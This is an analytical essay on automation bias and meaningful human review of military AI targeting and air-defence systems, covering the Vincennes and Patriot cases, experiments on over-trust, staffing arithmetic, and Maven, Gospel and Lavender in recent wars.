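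The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter after an operator's console briefly registered a military transponder code they associated with F-14s. The signal was real, but it probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, which the Iranian air force also used. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The console also kept querying the area around the airport until someone changed the setting by hand, so a parked aircraft's reply could seem to come from the airliner. The code never appeared again, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

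An officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor overlooked the flight partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved a change of time zone and the plane was late.

The crew's second mistake is harder to explain. As the aircraft came close, the sailor who coordinated tracking information reported several times that it was descending and gaining speed, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking his own display. The captain was busy with the gunboats and was following the battle on large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Medical specialists whom the Navy sent to the Gulf suggested that stress and expectation had distorted the sailor's perception, so that he took in only information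 that fitted an attack.

Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that, because the aircraft was still unidentified, heading for the ship and not answering warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide after first hearing of it. If Crowe was right, the captain might have fired even if everybody had read their displays correctly. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-threat adviser, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

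The American military was investigating itself, and Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, so his conclusions about blame deserve some suspicion. The findings from the data tapes are more convincing, because they contradicted the Navy's own crew.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of bias against automation, but that does not quite fit these events. The adviser trusted what a colleague told him and never looked at the altitude on his display, so he did not see the reading and reject it. The false "F-14" label came from believing a piece of equipment too readily.

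### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the two services is still useful because Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things. Both can identify tracks, warn of threats and, in their most automated settings, fire unless a person intervenes. An Aegis crew can switch on separate sets of rules for querying transponders, identifying aircraft or removing false tracks, one at a time or together. This gives the crew some of the intermediate choices that Hawley found lacking in Patriot.

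The services also gave their crews different instructions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people, and several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

The same manual told sailors to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right IFF response. A Patriot crew reasoned much the same way about the Tornado. The Navy's greater scepticism about its equipment therefore did not protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if the crew had no time to check further.

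The comparison also does not establish which service is safer. The two systems do different jobs, and we can learn little from a handful of disasters without knowing how often each crew had to decide. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both aviators ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a near miss with a second jet and a crew under strain from an attack that came earlier than they had expected, and calls some of the causes systemic. The Navy's preference for human decisions has not ended such accidents, though this one provides less evidence about trust in automation than the Patriot cases do.

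### Has air defence lowered the standard of control?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defence has changed what states accept as human control. Armed forces automated these systems gradually over decades, which left operators with little time to decide and a limited understanding of how the system reached its result. Bode and Watts think the everyday use of these weapons has set a low standard for human control without open debate, because governments treat them as normal. They think this standard could shape what states accept in newer weapons.

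Hawley's experience supports part of this. American air and missile defences had operated for about twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He writes that officials and developers would confidently say a system met the requirement even if that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

There are good objections, however. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and the Air Force took firing decisions away from the batteries, so at least one military responded to failure by demanding more human control. It is also unclear whether human control was ever better. People did most of the identifying aboard the Vincennes, and they got it wrong. And a government that accepts very little human control over intercepting a missile seconds from impact may not accept so little over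 an attack on a person.

Patriot's history weakens this last objection. Engineers designed the automatic mode's logic for use against nuclear warheads in space, where it made sense, and the Army later relied on it in skies full of allied aircraft. No one seems to have decided that friendly pilots should bear a risk that had been acceptable in a nuclear war. Bode and Watts are therefore persuasive about how a standard can slip inside an armed force, but it is harder to show that states in general have accepted the lower standard.

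### From written rules to machine learning

Engineers wrote the classification criteria that misclassified the Tornado, so the board of inquiry could read them and conclude that they were too broad. A machine-learning system learns its criteria from examples, and there may be no comparable list to read. Its users would have to find such a weakness by testing the system on many cases, ideally including friendly jets coming in to land. This makes it harder to warn a crew about where the system is likely to fail.

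Hawley expects the human problems to carry over to newer technology, and he saw them neglected in self-driving cars too. This seems right for boredom, loss of skill and misplaced confidence, which do not depend on how the software works. Time pressure carries over less well, because a Patriot crew had to decide before a supposed missile reached them, while an analyst reviewing names for a target list usually has no such deadline unless her commanders impose one.

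The evidence is also one-sided, because boards of inquiry investigate disasters and have no reason to study the launches that crews rightly stopped. Readers can learn from these cases how supervision fails, but not how often it works.

Mistakes in target lists are also harder to detect. The British knew at once that they had lost a Tornado, and investigators had its wreckage, its data recorder and witnesses from both countries. When an army bombs a civilian whom its software wrongly listed as a fighter, it may record a successful strike, and its analysts could repeat the mistake for months without realising it.

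## How often do people trust AI advice too much or too little?

Experiments can give a better idea than accident reports of how often people trust a machine too much or too little. Researchers know the right answer in every case, so they can plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it, as well as how many reject good advice. The drawback is that most participants are students or members of the public doing simple tasks with no lives at stake.

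### A faulty aid in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people who flew a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and some gauges, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone.

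Half of the students had a computer that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that it could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Students could check an instruction just by looking at another part of the same screen.

Each student faced 100 events. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). These were errors of omission. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), which were errors of commission. Nine of them followed all six, and one followed none.

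Professional pilots did no better in a related trial. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights during which a false engine-fire message appeared. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit offered five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

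Over all 100 events, students with the computer responded correctly to 88.7 on average, against 83.7 for those without it. They got about eleven more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the computer failed. According to the summary of the 1999 article, people without the computer outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the events on which it failed. If the differences per event stayed the same, students would do worse with the computer once it failed on more than about one event in five.

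The students expected the computer to make mistakes but still followed some of its wrong instructions. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the computer does not explain their errors. A better predictor was whether they felt that the computer had taken responsibility for the gauges and the map off their hands. Those who felt this more strongly followed more of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today likens this to the way people slack off when they share a job with others.

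In a follow-up by Skitka's group, 144 students used a similar aid, some alone and some in pairs. They missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions, and working in pairs made no detectable difference. This suggests that adding a second person may not solve the problem, although the students had only a few minutes' practice, unlike a crew that has worked together for months.

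### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to military work. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

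People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn examined how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured with an index of familiarity, experience and factual knowledge. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, and then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this view, complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know it well strike a better balance.

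The switching rates alone don't establish that interpretation. A switch is not necessarily an error, since someone who drops a wrong answer after good advice has used the AI well. People with the most background also switched less often than the novices whom Horowitz and Kahn call averse. We need other evidence to treat a low rate as aversion in novices but good judgement in experts.

When people who had done badly during practice changed their answers after AI advice, some changes corrected a mistake and others created one. Among those with the least AI background, about 50% of these changes were helpful, so the advice did about as much harm as good. The share was nearly 70% among those with the most AI background.

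However, only 25 of the 9,016 respondents were at the expert end of the curve, with both knowledge questions fully right. Respondents were also not assigned to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The curve is a plausible hypothesis. It is slightly worrying for an army that plans to give everybody a short introduction to AI, because that might leave them at the point where people rely on it most.

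### Random advice on whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes feel much higher by telling participants that they were flying armed drones and reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

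A humanoid robot then offered its opinion. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Its advice was random and contradicted them half the time. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot contradicted them. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after a contradiction, only slightly better than chance. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. In a second experiment, which varied how human the robot looked, people also reversed themselves in most cases of disagreement.

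Participants still used some judgment. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers at random, accuracy would have dropped to about 46%, but it stayed higher because they reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. They were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the other way round.

Whether this counts as overtrust is debatable. Participants' confidence averaged only 55 out of 100, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure than those who did not. They had no gauge to check and never found out whether the robot was right. Deferring to a partner that seems competent is not foolish in that position, but the participants assumed the robot was competent without being given any evidence. Those who rated it as more intelligent deferred more often. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real military targeting, so 58% is not an estimate of how often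 a drone crew would defer.

Some of this may be ordinary respect for a second opinion. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of the cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human. Nearly all of them changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The dilemma had no right answer, and every cadet received advice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answer just because they were asked again. Still, the robot had about as much influence as the human. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser was described as extensively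 tested.

### West Point cadets and the public

Most of these participants were civilians, and soldiers might behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), an experiment in the US military that measured which kinds of AI participants would trust. They summarise his research, some of it with Robert Sparrow, as showing that military participants trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it. But the pilots who shut down their engines also had sensible opinions, so an officer's views on oversight may not predict what she does when the information on her screen conflicts with her own judgment.

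In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested behaviour directly by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger.

The study counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see every feature they needed. In these rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

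Those percentages understate the risk of people following wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of 870 trials with wrong AI advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, but they do not overlap. These estimates are more useful than the overall percentages to a commander who wants to know how likely an officer is to follow wrong AI advice.

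Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because they counted every trial in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch answers, which seems to include people who had already given the right answer.

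The researchers say they analysed only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 520 easy rounds with advice of any kind. The researchers report 516, so they almost certainly included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Roughly half of the 516, or about 258, would have had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. Most of them had probably identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer because the AI agreed, rather than refusing a correction. The study therefore doesn't establish how often either group refused a correction it needed.

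Similarly, wrong advice cannot mislead a person who has already chosen the wrong answer. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public only 52%, so the cadets probably started with more correct answers that wrong advice could change. This makes their low error rate more impressive, but their skill may also explain it, since people who are good at a task need advice less. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

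The cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The matched public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, but in both the cadets switch about three-fifths as often as the public. Relying more on well-tested advisers would be sensible with real equipment, but it could not help in the experiment, because those advisers were wrong just as often as the others.

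West Point teaches every cadet about AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that this training made the difference, since cadets were not assigned to receive it or go without it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless credits the training in its headline. In the study's adjusted analysis, people with more AI background did not follow wrong advice less often, which is a reason to doubt that knowing about AI protected them. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey.

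The comparison has other weaknesses. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but people's willingness to believe an AI may well have changed between the two surveys. The public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women, while 72% of the cadets were men. Horowitz himself told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

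Finally, the experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to miss something the AI had failed to flag. Skitka's students missed 41% of such events. An officer who resists bad advice might still overlook what the software leaves out, but nobody has tested the cadets for this.

### When review adds errors

Suppose that software sorts vehicles into military and civilian, and a person reviews every result. Because there are only two categories, she corrects a wrong result by overturning it and spoils a right one by doing the same. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong results that she catches, and *r* the share of correct results that she overturns. The share of wrong results after her review is:

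*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

The first part is the mistakes she misses, and the second is the mistakes she adds. The table shows what happens to 1,000 results in three cases.

| Software errors (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct results overturned (*r*) | Wrong before review | Missed | Added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 50 | 20 | about 10 | about 30 |
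| 1% | 60% | 1% | 10 | 4 | about 10 | about 14 |

In the first case, the reviewer catches most of the software's mistakes and seldom rejects a correct result, yet the error rate rises from 5% to 5.8%. Correct results outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so overturning even a small share of them adds many mistakes. If she overturns only 1% of the correct results, the error rate falls to about 3%.

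Review reduces errors only if *c* divided by *r* is greater than (1 − *e*) divided by *e*. When the software is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. When it is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. This is why the same reviewer, performing equally well, cuts errors by two-fifths in the second case but increases them in the third.

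A reviewer with no information of her own cannot tell which of the software's results are wrong. If she rejects results on a hunch, she is as likely to reject any given correct result as any given wrong one. If the software is right more than half of the time, her rejections will do more harm than good on average, so telling her to be more sceptical would not help.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose the 1,000 results are names proposed for a target list, and the 50 wrong ones are civilians. The reviewer in the first case removes 30 civilians and 38 fighters from the list. She has raised the number of mistakes, but most people would think the army better off with her. The balance is different for an air-defence crew, because rejecting a correct missile warning may get people killed. An army therefore needs to know *c* and *r* separately, and to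 decide how many correct results it will give up to stop one wrong one.

The numbers in the table are invented, and the experiments do not provide real ones for trained officers using a system in service. The students in Skitka's study resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions, which gives a rough estimate of *c*. If software is wrong 6% of the time, a reviewer who catches 35% of its mistakes reduces the total number of errors only by overturning fewer than about 2.2% of its correct results.

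### Why better systems can breed more bias

The table holds the reviewer's behaviour constant, but people change how they check a system as they get used to it. In a 2016 review of the research, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes the bias more likely. The finding does not fully support this, because an aid with varying accuracy may keep people alert by being unpredictable, whatever its average accuracy.

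There are good reasons to expect people to miss more of a tool's errors when those errors are rare. As Sterz and colleagues point out, a busy person has little reason to check a tool that is nearly always right. Rare errors also give her little practice in spotting them. An analyst who goes through forty names will see about two mistakes if one result in twenty is wrong, and can learn what they look like, but she may work for weeks without seeing any if only one in a thousand is wrong.

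People may also take more risks when they feel protected. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) compares military AI with road safety, where drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. The paper notes that later research found a less clear link between safety measures and risk-taking than the early studies had claimed. Similarly, a commander who believes his software rarely misidentifies vehicles might accept less evidence before a strike.

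Automation bias can increase even as harm falls, if the system becomes more accurate. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and a wary military analyst catches 60% of its mistakes, so 4% of all results are mistakes she misses. A new version is wrong only 2% of the time. She relaxes and catches only 20% of its mistakes, which counts as greater automation bias, but the mistakes she misses now make up only 1.6% of all results.

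The danger comes when the system becomes less accurate and the analyst doesn't check it more carefully. If the army moves the new version to a region where the vehicles look different, it may again be wrong 10% of the time. If she still catches only 20% of its mistakes, she will let through errors in 8% of all cases, twice as many as with the old version, which she didn't trust. Until she sees the system fail, she has no reason to check more carefully unless somebody tells her that its error rate has changed.

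## Can human review keep up with the number and speed of AI outputs?

An analyst who learns that her software has started making more mistakes still needs time to find them. Her time to check each recommendation depends on how many arrive and how soon somebody must act on it. An army can handle more recommendations by adding analysts, but that doesn't give anyone longer to decide about a truck that will drive away in five minutes.

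Armies publish very little about how long their reviewers spend on each case. Most of what we know about American, Israeli and Ukrainian practice comes from officials' speeches, anonymous soldiers and counts of strikes.

### The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main decision-support system for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. A user then selects the target, compares the weapons that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen.

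The best-known statistic about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and a visit to one exercise. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The study reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the "performance" of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war.

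Probasco does not define performance or give an error rate for either cell, and says it would be inappropriate to publish details of a system still in use. The general who championed the project judged its progress by how efficient targeting was. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so wrong choices killed no one. The comparison is good evidence that far fewer people can move targets through the process, but it does not establish that they check those targets equally well. Kahn and colleagues cite it as showing a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, although Probasco's figures compare staff numbers, not time.

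Army leaders told Probasco's team that they also aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks.

The published figures on Maven's accuracy are old. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and did worse outside deserts. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer error rate.

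### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, puts the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, which is consistent with the 300 to 500 a day that Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) estimates for the period after the third week.

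Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools. The Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can work at once and some of the first day's targets may have been on file for years. The totals also leave out recommendations that people rejected.

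On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval compound. In *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli writes that preliminary American findings suggest the targeting data was about nine years out of date. He argues that compressing the work to seconds removed the time in which somebody would have checked the data.

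That is plausible, but the Pentagon has not released its full findings, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the strike unclear. An old file could also have gone unchecked through years of peace, without any time pressure. Oktenli acknowledges that armies struck the wrong buildings because of outdated information long before they had AI.

### Gospel and Lavender

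The Israeli army used two systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel mainly marks buildings, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to add about 50 Gaza targets a year to the army's list, while Gospel produced 100 a day, about 730 times the old rate.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 published the accounts of six intelligence officers, one of whom said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person the AI system Lavender had marked, just to make sure the target was male (+972 Magazine, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*). The excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) puts the system's error rate at about 10%. Another officer had earlier told Middle East Eye that human review of every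 target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

The army denied the allegations. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) records that it called Lavender a database, not a system, and said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. That is what the rules require, but the officers were describing what they did.

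A Washington Post investigation that December, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reported instead that early in the war about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock, and that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call the reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect".

Their conclusion goes further than the evidence. The same investigation found that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another source said that at times the only required check was that the target was male, which closely matches the 20-second account. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, who may have served in different units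 or at different times. Review times probably varied widely, and the minimum standard seems to have fallen just as the army wanted more targets.

### Danger, jamming and missing staff in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers software finds up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in footage from drones and cameras, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still confirm each target and decide whether to spend ammunition on it. Officials say the software filters information for people to judge and does not replace their judgement.

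Ukraine has trouble keeping the people who review AI outputs alive and in their posts. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to an elite Russian drone unit. Frontline units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they should have, and some have 30%. The remaining operators each have more footage to review and less rest. When an experienced operator dies, the unit also loses whatever that person had learned about the software's mistakes.

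Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. Some Ukrainian drones therefore use software to navigate through jamming or to steer the last stretch to the target. If the link fails on the way, the operator who approved the launch can no longer see whether a supposed armoured vehicle is actually a tractor, or call off the attack.

The Cipher Brief asks when human validation becomes a fiction, but it gives no measurements of how long Ukrainian reviewers take or how many errors they catch. It also describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevented.

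### How many reviewers does it take?

The number of reviewers who must be at work equals the number of recommendations per hour times the minutes each review takes, divided by 60. The table assumes 120 recommendations an hour. It also gives a second figure for reviewers who spend 70% of their time reviewing, because they need breaks and handovers and recommendations do not arrive evenly.

| Time per review | Reviewers working without a break | Reviewers at 70% occupancy |
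|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 6 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 29 |
| 5 hours | 600 | 858 |

Reviews of 20 seconds are appealing partly because one person can approve everything. Giving every case five hours would take 858 reviewers, and no army will keep that many on duty for this job, so if some cases need five hours, somebody has to decide which ones.

The spare capacity in the last column is necessary. With exactly 20 reviewers, each taking ten minutes per recommendation, the queue keeps growing because time spent waiting for work can't be made up later. In a standard queueing model, where recommendations arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait is nearly eight minutes with 21 reviewers and about three seconds with 29.

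Twenty-nine reviewers who spend ten minutes on each case can finish at most 174 cases an hour. If the number of incoming cases doubles from 120 to 240 for an hour, at least 66 will be left in the queue. The reviewers' commander can accept the delay, drop some cases or cut the review time to seven minutes. Cutting the review time is the easiest choice to make and the hardest for an outsider to notice.

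An army has to repeat the calculation for every stage of approval. If analysts pass half of the 120 recommendations to lawyers who need 15 minutes for each, the army also needs 22 lawyers on duty. These figures count only the people on duty at one time, and covering day and night takes several times as many.

Simple arithmetic suggests that people could have had time to review each target in two recent wars. Ten people on duty could have spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets American forces struck on the first day in Iran, and 60 people could have spent an hour on each. Israel announced on 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into its war, that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. If a third of the 300 soldiers in the target centre were on duty at any time and did nothing but review those targets, they could have spent about five hours on each.

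They certainly had other work and must also have reviewed proposals that never led to a strike, so the true figure was lower. Still, a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain reviews of 20 seconds. A rich army that chooses its targets in advance seems to have the resources to review them carefully, but whether it does depends on what its commanders ask for.

Adding reviewers does not give them more time when deadlines are short. The crew of a Patriot missile system in automatic mode had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*.

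### One person, several vehicles

Staffing works differently when a person supervises vehicles that move and act on their own. Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can look after the fan-out:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Suppose a drone can patrol for eight minutes before its operator has to spend two minutes checking what it has found. During the next eight minutes she can attend to four other drones, so her fan-out, the number of drones she can handle, is 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5. If she also needs two minutes to remember what each drone was doing, every intervention takes four minutes and her fan-out drops to 8 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.

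The formula assumes that the drones need the operator one at a time, but two may find something at the same moment. In a queueing model with the original averages but random timing, each of five drones waits an average of about two and a half minutes for her attention, even though she is idle a fifth of the time. With three drones, the average wait is just under a minute. A drone circling an empty field can wait, but the delay may be fatal if a drone has mistaken a bus for an army truck and will attack unless she stops it.

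Experiments also suggest a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which people supervised several Tomahawk missiles in flight. At both a slow and a fast pace, those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well than those with 8 or 12. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The missile experiment had only 13 or 14 people in each group, and the researchers warn that the results are narrow, so an army should not treat 16 as a safe number for other vehicles. If a drone needs constant attention, one person can control only about one.

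### Why checking takes time

A reviewer can read a man's name, a score and a short summary in 20 seconds. Checking them against evidence from outside the system takes much longer. She may have to listen to the original phone call with a translator, ask when an informant last saw the man, or wait for a drone to fly over his house.

Some checks that look independent rely on the same data they should be testing. According to the NZ Herald, Israeli soldiers used face recognition to compare pictures of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared accurate, but they confirmed only that the man in the house was the man in the database. If he should never have been in the database, the check would repeat the mistake. Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming whether these people were still active militants.

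Senior commanders were in a worse position because their reports did not distinguish algorithms' findings from those of human sources. When two reports agreed, commanders could not tell from them whether two people had seen the same thing or both reports had come from one program.

A second source can catch far fewer errors if it relies on the same data as the first. Suppose 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong. An independent second source that wrongly confirms one error in five would leave 20 wrong names on the list. A second source that relies on the same phone records as the first might leave 90. In either case, an army could truthfully report that it had two sources for every name left on the list.

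The Minab school illustrates the same point, whatever part AI played. A Reuters investigation found that the school had a website and was active on social media. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separated the school from the naval compound by 2016. Someone who studied the old target file for an hour would still have seen a military building, but a recent photograph might have corrected the mistake in minutes.

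Gathering independent evidence sometimes takes little of a reviewer's working time. She can read another file while a drone is on its way to look at a house. The main drawback is delay, which a commander can usually accept for a building but often cannot for a moving vehicle.

### Does speed make approval meaningless?

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of a US congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

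Defenders of the technology reply that its speed gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and about 3% analysing it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it.

Cukor had an interest in Maven's success and his percentages are rough, but they illustrate the choice between analysing each target for longer and processing more targets. Suppose a target used to need 97 minutes of collecting and three of analysis, and software cuts the collecting to seven minutes. An analyst could then spend half an hour thinking about the target and still finish in 37 minutes, or keep the analysis at three minutes and get through ten targets in the time one used to take.

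Most of the public evidence suggests that commanders have preferred more targets. The Israeli army required less corroboration as its output of targets rose. Yossi Sariel, who led its signals intelligence unit, had written that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck". The US Army measures its goal in decisions per hour. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries mainly use AI systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

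Faster detection also creates decisions that nobody would otherwise have faced. During the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said all three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

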